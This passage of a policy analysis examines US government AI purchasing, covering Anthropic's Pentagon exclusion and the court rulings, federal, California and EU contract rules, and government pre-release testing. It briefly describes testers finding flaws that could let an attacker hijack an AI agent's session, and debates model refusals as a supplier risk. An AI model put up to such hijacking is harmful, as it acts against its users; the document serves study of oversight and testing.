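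The company argued that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing it for speaking. It cited the two posts, in which Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

### Judge Lin's ruling

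Lin blocked the directives and the designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, less than four weeks after the posts. In August, without a trial, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair process, violated the procurement statute and acted arbitrarily. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against several agencies that had taken no final action.

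Her ruling relied heavily on how Claude works once the military has it. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a mission. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot see the military's prompts, change the model, or shut it down. To replace the model, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government then stopped relying on the risk of remote sabotage and argued only that a future version might arrive already compromised.

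Lin also found serious problems with the procedure. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The determination came two business days after he publicly announced the result.

She thought the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fear, because Michael was still trying to sign a contract with a company he had just described as an unacceptable threat. By the government's reasoning, the risk would also have remained if Anthropic had accepted its terms on 27 February, since a company that might secretly alter its models could do so under any contract.

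### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The three appeals judges had refused in April, during the war with Iran, to suspend the exclusion under the newer statute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced their order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets vital AI technology during a conflict. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

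On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Katsas relied on what Anthropic puts into the model beforehand, so he did not need to show that the company could access a running system. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse some tasks altogether, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". These refusals, together with the disagreement over a military operation abroad, left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

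The evidence about refusals is weaker than it appears. In Lin's court, the government repeatedly cited the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but these involved only the commercial version of Claude. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

The judges also disagreed about the speech claim. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, he found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. Lin had found no urgency that could justify acting before hearing from Anthropic.

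The courts disagree partly because their cases differed. Along with the designation, Lin was judging the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which are much harder to defend as protection for military systems. Her statute was also narrower. But the events were the same, and it is hard to accept both courts' accounts of why the Pentagon acted. Lin's account seems more convincing for the February posts, which had no obvious purpose other than to make an example of Anthropic. But the refusal could plausibly have been enough reason for the exclusion.

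In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation. He argues that Congress's statements about the 2018 law point to a different kind of threat.

CCIA, a computer industry trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, was more worried about other suppliers. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The concern is reasonable, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

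Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, with no settlement. The government had also appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

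For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, agencies cannot carry out the president's ban, and defence contractors can use Claude for their other work.

### A general rule for suppliers

On 5 June 2026, between Lin's injunction and the final rulings, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that turned the government's response to Anthropic into a rule for all companies. Agencies must end their contracts with any company that repeatedly acts contrary to the memorandum's policy, though they can obtain waivers of up to a year.

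This rule is milder than what happened to Anthropic, since a single refusal would not clearly count as a repeated pattern. Developers can also plan for a written rule more easily than for a social media post. But the rule gives every supplier a standing reason to avoid disputes. The waivers will probably help developers whose models are hard to replace, because an agency with a good substitute doesn't need a waiver.

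NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and tested. A developer that wants government work therefore has reason to do more testing and to impose fewer restrictions on use.

These demands can conflict. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model misidentifies targets too often to control a weapon. If the developer reports the error rate and leaves the decision to the Pentagon, it satisfies both demands. If it instead writes a ban into the contract, as Anthropic did, it risks losing the business for acting on its own test results. Leaving the decision to the Pentagon is acceptable if the Pentagon has independent testers and takes their warnings seriously, but it has recently cut the number of testers by about half.

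### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's executives told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". They expected it to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the 2025 agreement.

The losses incurred by late March were smaller and less precisely documented. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Several law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

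This evidence comes from Anthropic's own executives, who had reason to emphasize the damage, but the government did not rebut it. In a brief that Lin quoted, trade associations reported similar trouble among contractors, including terminated contracts, frozen partnerships, and uncertainty about what to do with products that already contained Claude's work. The Industry Trade Associations (2026) also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

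A developer could lose civilian business because of a restriction that affects only military users. A contractor that has to rebuild a product because its model supplier had a dispute with the government will look for a supplier less likely to have one next time. It may then use that supplier's model for all its customers, since maintaining two versions costs more.

The government responded that Anthropic's revenue kept growing between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already blocked the broadest measures. But the exclusion under the newer statute remained legally in force throughout, because the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it. The company still grew quickly, so it can evidently survive exclusion from defence work. Its growth is much weaker evidence of what a boycott by every military supplier would have cost, because the courts stopped it after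 27 days.

Anthropic had the money to fight in two courts at once and enough commercial customers to withstand losing some. A start-up that gets half its sales from the military could go bankrupt before the first hearing if it faced a similar order.

Refusing may also have benefited Anthropic. Its supporters in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Such support could help a company recruit researchers or reassure customers who worry about surveillance. No public data separates this effect from the general growth in demand for Claude, so any commercial gain is unproven.

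Anthropic says it valued the restrictions for their own sake. In the model of the developer's choice, the term B(s) represents this value, and its size made Anthropic unusual. The company knew about both threats for two days and still refused.

### The Mythos exception

The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April, Amodei and the White House discussed possible collaboration. Lin cited news reports of early use of Mythos at NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. Discussions were continuing when she ruled in August.

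Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. A more charitable explanation is that agencies accepted a risk in cybersecurity that they would not accept in combat, where a refusal could lead to deaths. But that does not easily explain why an agency would use a suspected saboteur's model to protect important software.

Other developers can learn from this case that an exceptional model gives a company some protection from the government's displeasure. Anthropic kept its restrictions and still had a model that agencies could not easily replace. A developer with an average model would have less room to refuse. A company that cares about its restrictions therefore has a reason to stay at the frontier, which may leave it less time for testing before each release.

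### Whether other developers changed course

Lin inferred that the government meant to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors. It is hard to tell whether the example worked. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in a hurried deal on the day of the directives. The threat to Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI, but so may the chance to replace a competitor. None of the eight suppliers that the Pentagon announced in May for its classified networks had publicly refused its terms, though some may have been willing to accept them all along.

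OpenAI also strengthened the limits on surveillance in its contract a few days later. A thoroughly intimidated developer would probably not have asked for that, although OpenAI still accepted the Pentagon's main demand.

No frontier developer filed a brief in its own name in the D.C. Circuit. The employees from OpenAI and Google acted as individuals, and trade associations presented the technology companies' views. Companies often let associations speak for them, so the lack of briefs from developers is only weak evidence of fear.

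The evidence of chilled speech is similarly limited. In Lin's court, 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations feared similar treatment of their own members. Anthropic itself continued to speak publicly. It did not have to show that anyone had actually stopped speaking, because the legal test is whether the government's actions would deter a person of ordinary firmness.

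Investors kept funding Anthropic, which raised more than twice as much in May, after the injunction, as it had in February. A group that included the Omidyar Network and several religious and socially minded investors supported the company in court. There is no public evidence that a large investor made funding conditional on Anthropic settling with the Pentagon, or on another developer avoiding a similar dispute.

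The two rulings imply different incentives for developers. If Lin is right that Anthropic was punished for its public statements, a developer could keep its restrictions and lower its risk of punishment by negotiating quietly. The public would then learn less about what models cannot safely do. If Katsas is right that the refusal was the reason, negotiating quietly would offer no protection, because the developer would be penalized for the restrictions themselves.

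The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also affect built-in safeguards, which the negotiations had not been about. A developer that reads the opinion cautiously might train fewer refusals into its government models, or give the Pentagon a detailed list of them in advance. The list would be better for safety, because military users would know what to expect and the developer could keep the refusals it considers essential. But the Pentagon might not accept such a list, since the court's majority counted restrictions that Anthropic had openly acknowledged as part of the risk.

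## Purchasing rules for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies buy many of the same models as the Pentagon but use them for work such as summarizing documents and answering questions about benefits. Their purchasing rules deal mostly with errors, bias and private data. The US government recently added rules on political neutrality, while California and the European Union (EU) put more weight on civil rights and documentation.

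### The budget office's two memos

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos to federal agencies on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems.

The strictest rules in M-25-21 are for "high-impact" AI. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) summarizes this as any system whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to essential services. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the operators, make sure a person can intervene, consult users and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using a system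 that falls short unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

These duties bind the agency, and M-25-22 requires agencies to write some of them into their contracts. A contract must let the agency test and monitor a high-impact system, and it must prohibit the supplier from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. Agencies also have to favour American AI and make sure they can move their data to another supplier.

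An agency that needs test results before it can use a system has reason to prefer a supplier that already has them. The memos are therefore likely to reward testing and reliability work. But the tests cover one agency's use of a model, so they would probably not show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks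 for them or can easily see them. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological bias.

OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to put the principles into contracts. They must ask every supplier for four things: a usage policy, a model card or similar summary of training and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about:

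- the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions a model receives before a user's request
- the kinds of output that the supplier's filters block
- the methods and results of bias tests
- training that took place abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations.

The four basic requests are a condition of eligibility, but they probably change little at frontier developers, which were already publishing most of this material. An agency would learn much more about a model's safeguards from the longer list, but Vought wanted agencies to limit extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. An agency could use the list to ask how a developer tests for political bias, but would struggle to use it to ask how the developer tests whether its model helps with biological weapons.

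The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can, which is good for security.

### The Energy Department's clause

In May 2026 the Energy Department turned this guidance into a contract clause for purchases in which AI is a main part of the product or service. The clause doesn't yet apply to the management contracts under which outside organizations run the national laboratories.

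A supplier must document where its system is unreliable, test it for political and demographic bias, and correct repeated errors at its own expense. It must warn the Department of Energy before changing safety policies or content filters in ways likely to affect the output's accuracy, neutrality or safety. If asked, it must also describe its red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses. These terms support testing and give the department some warning if a developer weakens a safeguard.

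The clause makes compliance "material" to payment. If a supplier breaks the rules and fails to fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend part of the system, record the failure for future buyers to see, or end the contract. In a False Claims Act case, the government has to show that a falsehood could have influenced its decision to pay, which a supplier that has signed this clause will find harder to dispute. The clause doesn't settle the question, because courts also consider whether the government kept paying after it learned the truth. A supplier that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

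The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. Tillipman points out that a model provider can therefore face federal requirements without signing a federal contract. But a small reseller has little power to impose terms on a frontier developer. If the developer refuses to share its test results, the reseller must either promise something it can't check or give up the sale. Vought told agencies that what they can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's cooperation.

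### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the government use, so its terms can apply to far more suppliers than the Energy Department's. The first public draft of its AI terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), resembled the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

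Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects the draft's timing to the dispute with Anthropic. The draft is dated February 2026, and Alston & Bird, another law firm, dates the initial version to January. GSA therefore probably started work before the government broke with Anthropic on 27 February, but after the Pentagon asked the company to accept all lawful uses.

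The ban on refusals would have required a supplier to switch off filters that enforced its own policies, but not to retrain its model or alter the weights, so the supplier could have kept refusals that the model learned in training. This would have given a developer that cared about a safeguard a reason to train it into the model, where it is harder to remove for one customer.

Suppliers objected to much of the draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents them, asked GSA to exempt incidental uses of AI and criticized a ban on foreign components. Bradley (2026), a law firm, warned that existing suppliers would have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts.

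In June, GSA revised its proposed AI contract clause, replacing the lawful-purpose licence with one that covered only the work described in each contract and removing the ban on refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA also replaced the ban on foreign models with a preference for American-controlled ones and stated that suppliers need not disclose weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

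Some objections remained after the revision. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but thought developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could not meet the flow-down terms. Jose Arrieta, a former chief information officer at the health department, approved of the ban on training with government data but told Federal News Network that the remaining limits on foreign control would leave only the largest cloud companies able to comply (*GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the neutrality rules, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

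The final version of the clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the clause's main terms. A contractor must make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" its model for accuracy and objectivity. The government can test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. If a change materially weakens the model's safety guardrails, the contractor must report it within seven days.

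GSA thus moved from a draft that would have overridden some safeguards to a clause that treats their loss as a problem. The Pentagon didn't make a similar retreat, perhaps partly because the two negotiated differently. The Pentagon dealt with developers one at a time and could threaten to replace any that refused. GSA published its draft and took comments from the whole industry, so suppliers could object together without any one standing out. GSA also had less need for the disputed terms, because few civilian tasks approach developers' limits on weapons or surveillance.

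### Models for a dollar

In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates prices for the whole government. Anthropic also charged $1 (per user, according to FedScoop's later reports), and Google $0.47 per agency.

The developers were paying for a chance at later sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serving an agency costs a developer $1 million in the trial year, and an agency that stays brings in $1.5 million in profit a year for the next three years. The later profit totals $4.5 million, so the trial pays for itself on average if the chance of keeping the agency is above about 22%. The developer also has to consider that if it doesn't join, thousands of officials would get used to its competitors' nearly free products.

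The prices did not last. OpenAI switched to charging by usage in September 2026. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month (Will 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), then replaced it with a 40% discount on usage fees. Google's offer was due to end on 15 November. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson 2026) described agencies as struggling with "dependency on promotional pricing". Usage fees can also be hard to budget for, since a few heavy users may account for most of the bill.

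When a product costs a dollar, threatening to withhold payment gives the government no leverage. In the model of the developer's choice, the relevant G is the expected profit from later contracts, and the government's leverage comes from deciding who can compete for them. That leverage was greatest in August 2025, before officials had built their work around particular models, so it would have been an easy time to ask for independent test results. Each month of use makes switching harder, which shifts power to the developer. The data-portability terms in M-25-22 should slow this shift, but staff would still have to change the habits they formed around the old product.

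Anthropic's new discount came eight months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using its models, an order that a court later blocked. Wilkinson thought the company's relations with civilian officials appeared solid. Its restrictions on military use evidently did not deter civilian buyers.

Small governments have the opposite problem, because developers have little to gain from pleasing them. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) describes nearly 30 technology trials that Royall's team ran for San Antonio. Some systems trained on closed campuses in distant cities often failed on San Antonio's streets. When the team added responsible-AI requirements to the city's purchases, it found that a single city lacked the market power to make the requirements effective. Royall wants cities to buy jointly under shared standards for accuracy, security and transparency.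 OneGov already pools demand on a much larger scale, but GSA has used it mainly to get lower prices.

### California and the European Union

California is a large enough customer to have more influence than San Antonio. Bidders for state contracts already have to declare on a standard form whether their product includes generative AI, and the department buying it must assess the risks. On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which gave state officials 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI suppliers. A company would attest to its policies and explain its safeguards in three areas:

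- the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, such as sexual images of children
- harmful bias in its models
- violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance and discrimination.

The order called for recommendations and did not itself impose these requirements on suppliers. The requirements would favour built-in safeguards and, for surveillance, restrictions on use. A developer that forbade mass surveillance could cite that policy in California a month after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for a similar one. The order also lets the state review a federal supply-chain risk designation and keep buying from the company if officials consider it improper.

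Attestation is a fairly weak check, as it was in the Pentagon's early cybersecurity rules. Even a policy that a company describes accurately may not work.

In the EU, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Buyers attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, which deals separately with price and liability.

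Under the high-risk version, the supplier must repeatedly identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Training and testing data must be relevant and representative. The supplier must provide technical documentation and instructions, and the system must keep logs so investigators can trace what happened. People must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop the system. The buyer can audit the supplier's compliance.

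No public body has to use these clauses, but they bind any supplier that signs them. Much of the high-risk version follows duties that the EU's AI Act will impose on suppliers of high-risk systems whatever their contracts say. For these systems, the clauses mostly let the buyer enforce the duties itself, without waiting for a regulator. They could make more difference for lower-risk systems, on which the act places few obligations.

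### One chatbot, three buyers

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a frontier developer's model. The chatbot asks residents about their income and household, then recommends to a caseworker whether they should get housing aid. A federal agency buys it through GSA, a California department buys it under the state's rules, and a European city buys it with the high-risk clauses. The recommendation strongly affects access to a public service, so the system is high-impact under M-25-21 and high-risk under the AI Act.

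| | Federal agency | California department | European city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Help the agency test accuracy and effects on applicants; allow government tests for bias and safety | Provide evidence for the state's risk assessment | Test accuracy, robustness, security and risks to rights throughout the system's life |
| Disclose | Usage policy, model card and user guide; any serious weakening of safeguards within seven days | Use of generative AI; policies on illegal content, bias and civil rights if the state adopts the certifications | Technical documents, data practices and logs, with a right of audit |
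| Change | Keep agency data out of commercial training; make reasonable efforts at objectivity | Adopt any policy it needs for an honest attestation | Add controls to override or stop the system; correct failures |

Suppose the chatbot wrongly rejects 3% of eligible applicants who write in English and 8% of those who write in Spanish. The federal agency should find this in its own testing, and rejected applicants could appeal under M-25-21. The neutrality principle would help little, because the fault isn't ideological. The supplier could truthfully tell California that it has a policy against bias, so the state would depend on its risk assessment to find the error. The European city could require the supplier to fix the problem and could audit the fix.

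Under these rules, all three buyers would learn about the chatbot but little about the frontier developer behind it. They would not routinely find out how well the developer protects its weights or whether the model helps with dangerous research.

### Whether the rules reach training

GSA's final clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to "train" the model for accuracy, but the contractor may be a reseller that trains nothing. Contractors must pass the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data, a limit Nvidia had argued for in its comments. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers, the developer may never handle that data, and the clause would not cover the company that trained the model. The Energy Department's clause avoids this gap because it covers subcontractors at every tier, whether or not they handle any data.

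Developers can also comply by adding a system prompt for government customers that calls for balanced answers, which is cheaper than retraining the model. They would probably retrain only if the prompt failed or if commercial customers wanted the same change.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published methods for measuring political bias soon after the July 2025 order. OpenAI's came out in October, and Anthropic's, which used paired prompts, came out in November. The order may have prompted this work, but Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Both companies also have customers of every political persuasion, so the order probably affected what they published more than how they trained their models.

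In Europe, the requirements that affect frontier training come from legislation, and a city's purchasing contract adds little to them. The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data and requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

### Neutrality as a safety measure

A hidden political slant in a model can do harm. If thousands of officials use the same model to draft letters or summarize research, even a small bias could affect many decisions without anyone noticing. The truth-seeking principle also addresses reliability, since a model that admits uncertainty is safer to use than one that invents an answer. Agencies can ask for system prompts, so they could look for faults like the one xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

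Testers can measure some kinds of bias fairly well. Suppose they give a model 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in the political party mentioned, and in 50 pairs the model refuses just one of the two requests. If it treated the parties alike, each party would usually account for 18 to 32 of those refusals, so a split of 40 to 10 is strong evidence of bias.

The result depends on whether the paired requests are equivalent, but GSA's drafts would let the government keep its test questions secret. Tillipman told Federal News Network that neutrality was a "very mushy term" and that undisclosed benchmarks would be tough for suppliers. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass the test, but it also lets officials change the standard without outsiders knowing.

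The two principles can also conflict. The Energy Department's clause says a system must not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A model that tells users vaccines don't cause autism follows the evidence, but it also disfavours a viewpoint. A cautious supplier might make such answers vaguer, which would make the model less reliable.

Civil liberties groups worry most about who decides what counts as ideology. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she supports testing for bias but warns that "unsolicited ideological content" could become an excuse to reject a supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the final clause to pressure suppliers, though he considered it much less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts.

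The neutrality rules help safety most where they require accuracy, disclosure and bias tests with a clear method. They are a poor substitute for tests of dangerous abilities or resistance to attack. They could also draw effort away from those tests, because few civilian buyers ask about them, while a supplier can lose a contract over its model's politics.

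## Government testing before release and access to federal sales

Civilian government buyers rarely ask about a model's dangerous abilities, but other parts of the government test for them, sometimes before release. Developers take part in these tests voluntarily. If agencies bought only from developers that took part, every supplier would have a reason to accept an outside check. Such a rule is predicted but not yet in place, though the government already has most of what it would need to apply one.

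### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the Commerce Department, known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

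CAISI can examine a model before and after release. It focuses on abilities that affect national security, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. This measures danger well, but testers learn little about how well the safeguards work in the version that customers get.

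The clearest public result of government testing is a security fix to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two flaws in the product. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken over its session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The skilled outside testers had caught flaws that the company missed, though it would have wanted to fix them whoever found them.

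CAISI published only some of its work. In late 2024 the office and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

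By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there had also been reporting informally to a White House office, at that office's request. An office that answers to the White House may find it harder to report findings that conflict with the president's view of a company.

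Ending the publication of test results also weakens the commercial incentive. A good public result could help a developer win over a cautious bank or hospital, which would raise R′(s), the extra revenue from more safety work. If the result is secret, the developer can only advertise that it took part.

### The June 2026 executive order

Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding flaws in software that it could help attackers as well as defenders. The government's response included a new testing process, which President Trump created on 2 June in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It has four parts:

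1. Officials develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether the model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

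The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The order states that this process does not authorize requiring a licence or approval to release a model. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

A draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due. Tillipman writes that technology leaders, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, had reportedly objected by phone. They worried that a voluntary review would become a licence in practice.

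The order moved the most important decision from a civilian standards office to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The two kinds of testing also have different purposes:

| | CAISI's agreements | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department office | Director of the NSA |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks that affect national security | Advanced cyber capabilities |
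| Timing | Before and after release | Before release to trusted partners |
| Outcome | Findings for the developer and the government | A "covered" or "not covered" decision |
| Public information | Some reports until June 2026 | No threshold or results |

### The unpublished framework

The order set a 1 August deadline for the detailed terms. On 3 August a White House official said the terms were final but gave no details of the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The government had also not said when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

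Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the terms under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little.

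The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government refused to release the most important documents, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September. The government withheld all 30 records it had identified, citing national security, confidential business information and the privacy of its deliberations. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

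The index does show that the process was already in use. It lists 28 messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that named the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first predates the framework by five weeks. But outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) identifies both gaps, among others.

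### From voluntary test to condition of sale

Jessica Tillipman argues that government purchasing can make the test compulsory even if the order's disclaimer is sincere. She starts with the developers' position as suppliers. Within days of the order, OpenAI promised to give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic praised the order. Cooperating might let them influence the terms, and a working voluntary scheme would help them argue against a mandatory one. But they also wanted more federal business and had seen how a dispute with the government hurt Anthropic.

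She describes three ways in which participation could become a condition of sale:

- Congress could require it by statute, as it did for accessible technology.
- The president could order it, and purchasing officials could turn the order into contract terms. The Energy Department's AI clause followed the "woke AI" order in this way after about ten months.
- An agency could ask about participation in a single solicitation, or a contracting officer could consider it when deciding whether a company is fit to do the work. This needs no new law or government-wide rule.

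Contractors would then pass the requirement on to model developers, through flow-down clauses or to protect themselves against False Claims Act suits.

Agencies that lack the skills to test a frontier model would also have a practical reason to rely on the government's assessment, since officials would not want to be blamed for choosing the model behind a serious breach. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the General Services Administration's platform for testing and adopting AI. The June order directs the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help other agencies, hospitals and utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Both arrangements could make a central assessment part of ordinary purchasing.

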